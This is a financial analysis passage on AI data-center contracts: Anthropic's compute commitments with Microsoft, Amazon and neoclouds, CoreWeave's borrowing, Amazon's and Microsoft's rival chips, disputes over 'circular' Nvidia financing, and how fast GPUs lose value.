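| Customer and provider | Amount | Period | Hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
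| Anthropic and Amazon | at least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Trainium |
| Anthropic and Nscale | about $45 billion | six years, from about the end of 2027 | Vera Rubin |
| Anthropic and Lambda | about $35 billion | several years | Vera Rubin |
| Anthropic and Volta Infra | $10 billion | six years | Vera Rubin |
| Meta and CoreWeave | up to $14.2 billion | six years | Nvidia GPUs |

Anthropic's contract with Microsoft is the most relevant to the January announcement. The companies announced in November 2025 that it would cover Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, with up to a gigawatt of capacity at first. Anthropic must pay the minimum whether or not it uses the machines. It can end the contract only if Microsoft breaches it, but it can cancel individual blocks of capacity that Microsoft has failed to deliver.

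Amazon's contract is more than twice as large, but it probably accounts for few Nvidia sales. InterCapital says it covers up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium2 and Trainium3, Amazon's own chips. If Anthropic spends less than $110 billion over the ten years, it has to pay Amazon the difference. The millions of Nvidia GPUs that Amazon has ordered or planned must be mostly for other companies. Garman said demand for them came from "almost every single customer segment", according to Haranas.

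Anthropic has also gone directly to smaller cloud companies for Vera Rubin. Its agreement with Nscale will use those machines, according to Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions to make sure AI demand never runs out*. The same site's *Anthropic’s $35 Billion Cloud Deal* gives the reported sizes of the Nscale and Lambda agreements and places the Nscale machines in West Virginia. Forkast reports a deal with Volta Infra for 133 MW of hydroelectric capacity in Norway. These are second-hand sources, and the Nscale figure dates from August, when the two sides were reportedly still negotiating.

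These deals give a rough idea of what Vera Rubin costs to rent. The investment research firm 22V Research (2026) put the Nscale and Lambda agreements at about $16 million per megawatt a year. For a rack drawing 227 kW, that is $3.6 million a year, or about $5.80 per GPU-hour. SemiAnalysis estimated the owner's cost at $3.57 per GPU-hour, so the provider would have a comfortable margin if it kept the rack busy. The Norwegian deal comes to $12.5 million per megawatt a year. Cheap hydropower may explain part of the gap, though the two figures may also be based on different ways of counting megawatts.

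OpenAI's contracts are also large, but harder to connect with Vera Rubin. In the autumn of 2025 it agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft's Azure, and $38 billion from AWS over seven years. The AWS agreement named the two Blackwell racks, GB200 and GB300. The Azure commitment covers cloud services in general, so it could pay for any generation of chip, including Microsoft's own. OpenAI does depend on Microsoft, which received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue (what it spends directly on providing its products), according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter analysis by capefearadvisors.

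CoreWeave's known large clients include Meta and OpenAI. In November 2025, Parameter reported a contract with Meta, a $6.5 billion expansion with OpenAI, and a sixth contract with a hyperscaler that CoreWeave didn't name. Converge Digest also lists CoreWeave among Anthropic's suppliers. Cognition, the first company to run a Vera Rubin cluster at CoreWeave, is much smaller than any of these.

Microsoft is both a customer and a competitor of the neoclouds. It accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's prospectus. In late October 2026, Microsoft told investors that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned, as Sean reports. It isn't clear whether any of the delayed machines are Vera Rubin racks.

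This kind of renting makes the industry's totals hard to calculate. If an AI developer orders computing from Microsoft and Microsoft rents the machines from a neocloud, both cloud companies can report a contract, even though the two contracts cover the same racks and serve the same user.

All these commitments depend on the developers' own sales. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic has fixed obligations while its customers can leave at any time. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due over the following year. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could keep paying for quite a while if growth stopped, but it couldn't pay $900.9 billion without growing a great deal.

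### Amazon's and Microsoft's competing chips

Amazon and Microsoft are trying to do more of this work without Nvidia. A company that designs its own chip pays a manufacturer to make it and avoids the large profit Nvidia adds to the price of a GPU. It can also leave out features its models don't need.

On 1 December, the day it put Vera Rubin on sale, Amazon also introduced **Trainium3SR**. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) describes how the system pairs Amazon's Trainium3 chip with a second chip built around SRAM, a very fast memory on the processor itself. Trainium3 processes the prompt, and the SRAM chip helps generate the answer, the step that depends most on memory speed. SRAM takes up far more silicon per bit than ordinary memory, so a system needs many such chips to hold a large model.

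Amazon's Ergo model produces 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the combined system. This peak speed doesn't measure how many users the system can serve at once, which largely determines the cost. Nvidia takes a similar approach with its Groq inference chips, and Amazon is buying those too. Trainium3SR is in limited preview, with more capacity to come over the next few months.

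Garman expects the first Trainium4 production systems in the second half of 2027. He said the chip will have ten times Trainium3's speed in four-bit arithmetic, five times its memory bandwidth and twice its memory. These ratios compare one Amazon chip with another, so they don't show whether Trainium4 will catch up with Rubin. When it arrives, it may also have to compete with Rubin Ultra.

On 13 October, Peddie (2026) reported in *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference* that Microsoft plans to roll out its Maia 300 chip in 2027. According to Kishan, a full system has 96 of the chips and produces up to seven times as many tokens as a rack of the previous Maia 200. Kishan also wrote that Microsoft expects 40% more tokens per watt than "leading GPU-based systems".

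The 40% is a forecast, and Kishan didn't specify the baseline GPU system, the model or the response speed. Engineers questioned the metric when Microsoft first announced the chip, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026). SemiAnalysis found Vera Rubin at least about twice as efficient as GB300 on DeepSeek-R1. If Microsoft's baseline was GB300, a 40% lead would leave Maia 300 behind Vera Rubin. If the baseline was Vera Rubin, Maia 300 would be more efficient on whatever work Microsoft measured.

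Even so, Microsoft intends to install several gigawatts of Maia chips from 2027 and make Maia the main inference system for its own products, according to InfoQ. If it succeeds, those products will need fewer Nvidia GPUs, though Microsoft could rent the freed GPUs to outside customers.

### Why they still buy from Nvidia

Many customers' software is already written for Nvidia chips. Developers have spent almost two decades building on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and a program tuned for one Nvidia GPU usually runs on the next generation with modest changes. Moving that program to Amazon's Trainium or Microsoft's Maia means replacing some libraries, rewriting the most computationally demanding parts and rechecking the model's answers.

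Anthropic has done this work, and trains and runs Claude on Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, matching each job to the chip that suits it best. Its software for distributing jobs among the chips took "years of significant investment", according to prospectus passages quoted in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). A company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on computing can recover that cost, but a bank or startup that rents a few racks probably can't, and will pay more for a machine that runs its existing code.

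Amazon and Microsoft also buy from Nvidia because the clouds already have more demand than capacity, and neither Trainium4 nor large numbers of Maia 300 will arrive before 2027. Their own chips face shortages too, because they need many of the same things as Nvidia's, including advanced factories, fast memory and packaging. Using both Nvidia's chips and their own lets them install more machines and gives them some protection if either design is late.

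GPUs are also more flexible. If Microsoft builds a hall of Maia chips for its own products and those products sell badly, it may struggle to rent the chips to anyone else, whereas it could offer Vera Rubin racks to almost any AI developer. Developers also keep changing how models work, and a specialized chip takes years to design, so its designers have to guess what models will look like when it arrives.

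These advantages may shrink. 22V Research expects Nvidia's share of Anthropic's machines to peak in 2027, and chips made with Broadcom, which helps design Google's TPUs, to exceed 70% of the total by the end of the decade. This is one firm's estimate for one customer, though Anthropic is among the largest buyers of computing. A smaller share of a much larger fleet could still mean more Nvidia GPUs than Anthropic uses today.

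Anthropic relies on the big clouds, but it warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could put their own needs first when capacity is short. To depend on them less, it has begun leasing machines more directly, with $125.2 billion in rent over five years, as Forlini reports. That puts some pressure on all three clouds, since their biggest customers are learning to do without them.

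### CoreWeave's borrowing

CoreWeave borrows to buy Nvidia's machines, signs customers to contracts lasting several years and uses their payments to repay the loans. It has no chip of its own to use instead, and no software or retail business to pay for its buildings.

Demand isn't its main problem at the moment. In August its chief executive described its capacity as "sold out", according to Gerut (2026), in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*. The backlog, meaning revenue that customers have contracted for but CoreWeave hasn't yet earned, rose from $104 billion in June to $132.5 billion at the end of September. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, gives these figures for the third quarter of 2026:

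| CoreWeave | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue in the quarter | $3.66 billion |
| Operating income | $207 million |
| Interest | $846 million |
| Net loss | $709 million |
| Debt at the end of September | about $46.9 billion |
| Planned capital spending in 2026 | $37 billion to $39 billion |

CoreWeave spent 23% of its revenue on interest, four times what it earned from operations. It plans to invest almost three times its expected 2026 revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion. The company pays for the racks before they bring in revenue, so these figures aren't necessarily a sign of failure when it is growing this fast. But it has to keep raising money until the backlog turns into revenue.

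CoreWeave's borrowing cost depends heavily on the type of loan. If its parent company borrows without security, lenders have only the company's promise to repay, so they demand a high rate. CoreWeave can instead borrow against a customer contract and the GPUs that serve it. The customer's payments then go toward that loan, and the lender can take the GPUs if CoreWeave fails to pay. When the customer is a company like Meta, the lender is relying largely on Meta's credit.

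CoreWeave is moving toward borrowing tied to customer contracts. Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said the parent company would not issue more unsecured debt at current rates through 2027. CoreWeave is preparing a loan tied to customer contracts at a yield of 7% to 7.5%, about half the yield on its high-risk bonds. On $5 billion, the lower rate would save about $350 million a year. CoreWeave also expects about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months, nearly two and a half times its quarterly revenue. These payments are in effect loans from customers that help fund the machines they will use.

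Investors remain divided over CoreWeave. Its shares fell by more than 40% in October amid fears of an AI bubble, then rose by more than 7% after the results, according to trend.at's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026). An analyst quoted by Dina still called the company "a structurally challenged business".

Nvidia supplies CoreWeave's machines and owns shares in the company, including $2 billion worth that it bought in January 2026, three weeks after the Vera Rubin launch. Until April 2032, Nvidia must also buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others, under an order with an initial value of $6.3 billion that CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025. This reduces the risk for CoreWeave's lenders, since an empty data center would still bring in some revenue.

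### Does Nvidia finance its own demand?

Critics call these arrangements "circular". They argue that Nvidia gives money to companies that spend it on Nvidia's chips, so part of its reported demand wouldn't exist without its own investments. The agreement between Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic shows how the circle works:

1. On 18 November 2025, Nvidia committed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.
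2. Anthropic committed on the same day to spend $30 billion on Azure. The minimum is now $44.9 billion, presumably because Anthropic has since contracted for more capacity.
3. Microsoft needs machines to serve that contract. The minimum averages $6.7 billion a year, which at 22V Research's price for Vera Rubin would rent about 420 MW, or 1,850 racks. At Bernstein's price of $9.1 million each, they would cost about $17 billion.
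4. Nvidia records its part of that $17 billion as revenue, and still owns its shares in Anthropic.

The $17 billion is only an illustration, because some of the machines will be Blackwell and server makers keep part of the price. But on these numbers, Nvidia's investment could equal about 60% of the sale it helped bring about. Economically, that is close to Nvidia selling the racks at a steep discount and taking the rest of the payment in the user's shares.

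The criticism was strongest when the companies signed. Anthropic's annualized revenue was then below $9 billion, according to Epoch AI, so the $30 billion promise was more than three years' sales at that rate. Having Nvidia and Microsoft as investors presumably made the promise more believable to others.

It is much weaker now. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, and the round included only "a portion" of the money that Nvidia and Microsoft had promised. Together they had promised at most $15 billion, so other investors supplied more than half of the round. By the third quarter, $10 billion was less than two months of Anthropic's revenue. The Azure contract began only in November, so Anthropic can pay for it from sales and other investors' money. Nvidia may have helped bring about the agreement, but it isn't paying for most of it.

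Nvidia's known support for CoreWeave is also small compared with the total. The $6.3 billion guarantee is less than 5% of the backlog, and the January share purchase would cover only about three weeks of this year's planned capital spending. Lenders and customers provide far more. The guarantee may still matter more than its size suggests, because lenders may offer better terms to a company that Nvidia visibly supports.

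Nvidia answered the general charge in a memo to analysts in November 2025. It denied that it relies on lending customers money to buy its products, as some telecom equipment makers did before the crash of 2001. It also argued that its investments are small compared with its revenue, and that the companies it invests in get most of their funding and revenue from sources other than Nvidia. Intrator has rejected the word "circular" for CoreWeave's dealings and describes them as companies working together to cope with a sudden shortage.

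The figures from CoreWeave and Anthropic mostly support these replies on present sales, but they don't show what would happen in a downturn, which is the other half of the criticism. If demand for AI fell sharply, Nvidia would simultaneously sell fewer chips, lose value on its shares in Anthropic and CoreWeave, and have to rent CoreWeave's unused machines. Such a downturn would cost Nvidia more if a larger share of its $540 billion in commitments to suppliers and customers is support for customers.

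Other suppliers also help finance their customers. Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option for up to $20 billion more, when Anthropic committed more than $100 billion to Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). That deal mainly involves Amazon's own Trainium chips. Epoch AI found that about $35 billion in debt is paying for Anthropic's TPU systems, and that Broadcom conditionally supports much of it if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom may therefore have to find new money just when its customer fails, whereas a shareholder can lose only what it has invested.

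Investments like these can also make reported profits look higher. Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mainly because its Anthropic shares rose in value, according to capefearadvisors. Amazon received no cash from that rise, and the gain could reverse if Anthropic's value fell.

### How quickly do the machines lose value?

Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about once a year, while CoreWeave depreciates its servers over six years, spreading their cost across that period in its accounts. Critics, most prominently the investor Michael Burry, argue that six years is too long for a chip that will soon have several faster successors, and that AI companies' profits are therefore overstated.

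Depreciating $10 billion of hardware costs $1.67 billion a year over six years, or $2.5 billion a year over four. The difference of $830 million is about equal to CoreWeave's annualized third-quarter operating income. A company that assumes six years but finds after four that nobody wants the machines has to write off the remaining third of their cost at once.

Vera Rubin costs 40% less per token than GB300, and about 25% less for training. If rents follow owners' costs, the owner of a GB300 rack would have to cut prices by the same percentages to compete, even though the rack may be only a year old.

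But an old rack can keep earning money after a better one appears. Its owner has already paid for it, so it is worth running as long as the rent exceeds the cost of power, repairs and space. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a 140 kW Blackwell rack costs about 16 cents per GPU-hour, while SemiAnalysis puts the full cost of a GB300 GPU, including its purchase, at $2.36 an hour. Rents could fall a long way before it made sense to switch the rack off.

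When electricity is scarce, an old rack takes up power that a new one could use. Going by Nvidia's MLPerf results for interactive inference, Vera Rubin does about 1.5 times as much work per megawatt as GB300. If a megawatt of Vera Rubin earns $16 million a year, a megawatt of GB300 would earn about $10.4 million at the same price per token. Replacing it would bring in $5.6 million more a year, but the new racks would cost around $40 million, so the upgrade would take about seven years to pay for itself. With the tenfold lead per kilowatt that Nvidia reported for AI agents on Kimi K3, it would take less than three years. Owners who mostly serve ordinary inference are therefore unlikely to replace Blackwell soon, but they might replace it early if most of their customers run long agent sessions.

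Intrator has answered the depreciation argument with rental prices. In November 2025 he said that when the contract for a large group of H100 GPUs, from the generation before Blackwell, ended, CoreWeave rented them out again within 5% of the original price. In its memo to analysts, Nvidia defended depreciating GPUs over four to six years as consistent with how long customers use them. Both replies rely on evidence from a severe shortage, when almost any working GPU could be rented out, so they don't show what a five-year-old machine would earn if supply caught up.

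In their accounts, the cloud companies assume different lifespans for their servers. From the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development. Amazon can more easily afford this caution because it has large profits from other businesses.

Long contracts move much of the risk from the chips' owner to the customer. Meta's agreement with CoreWeave runs for six years, the same period over which CoreWeave depreciates its equipment, so Meta must keep paying even if a much better chip comes out in the second year. Developers who signed such contracts have in effect bet that their own customers will pay enough for the output of aging chips.
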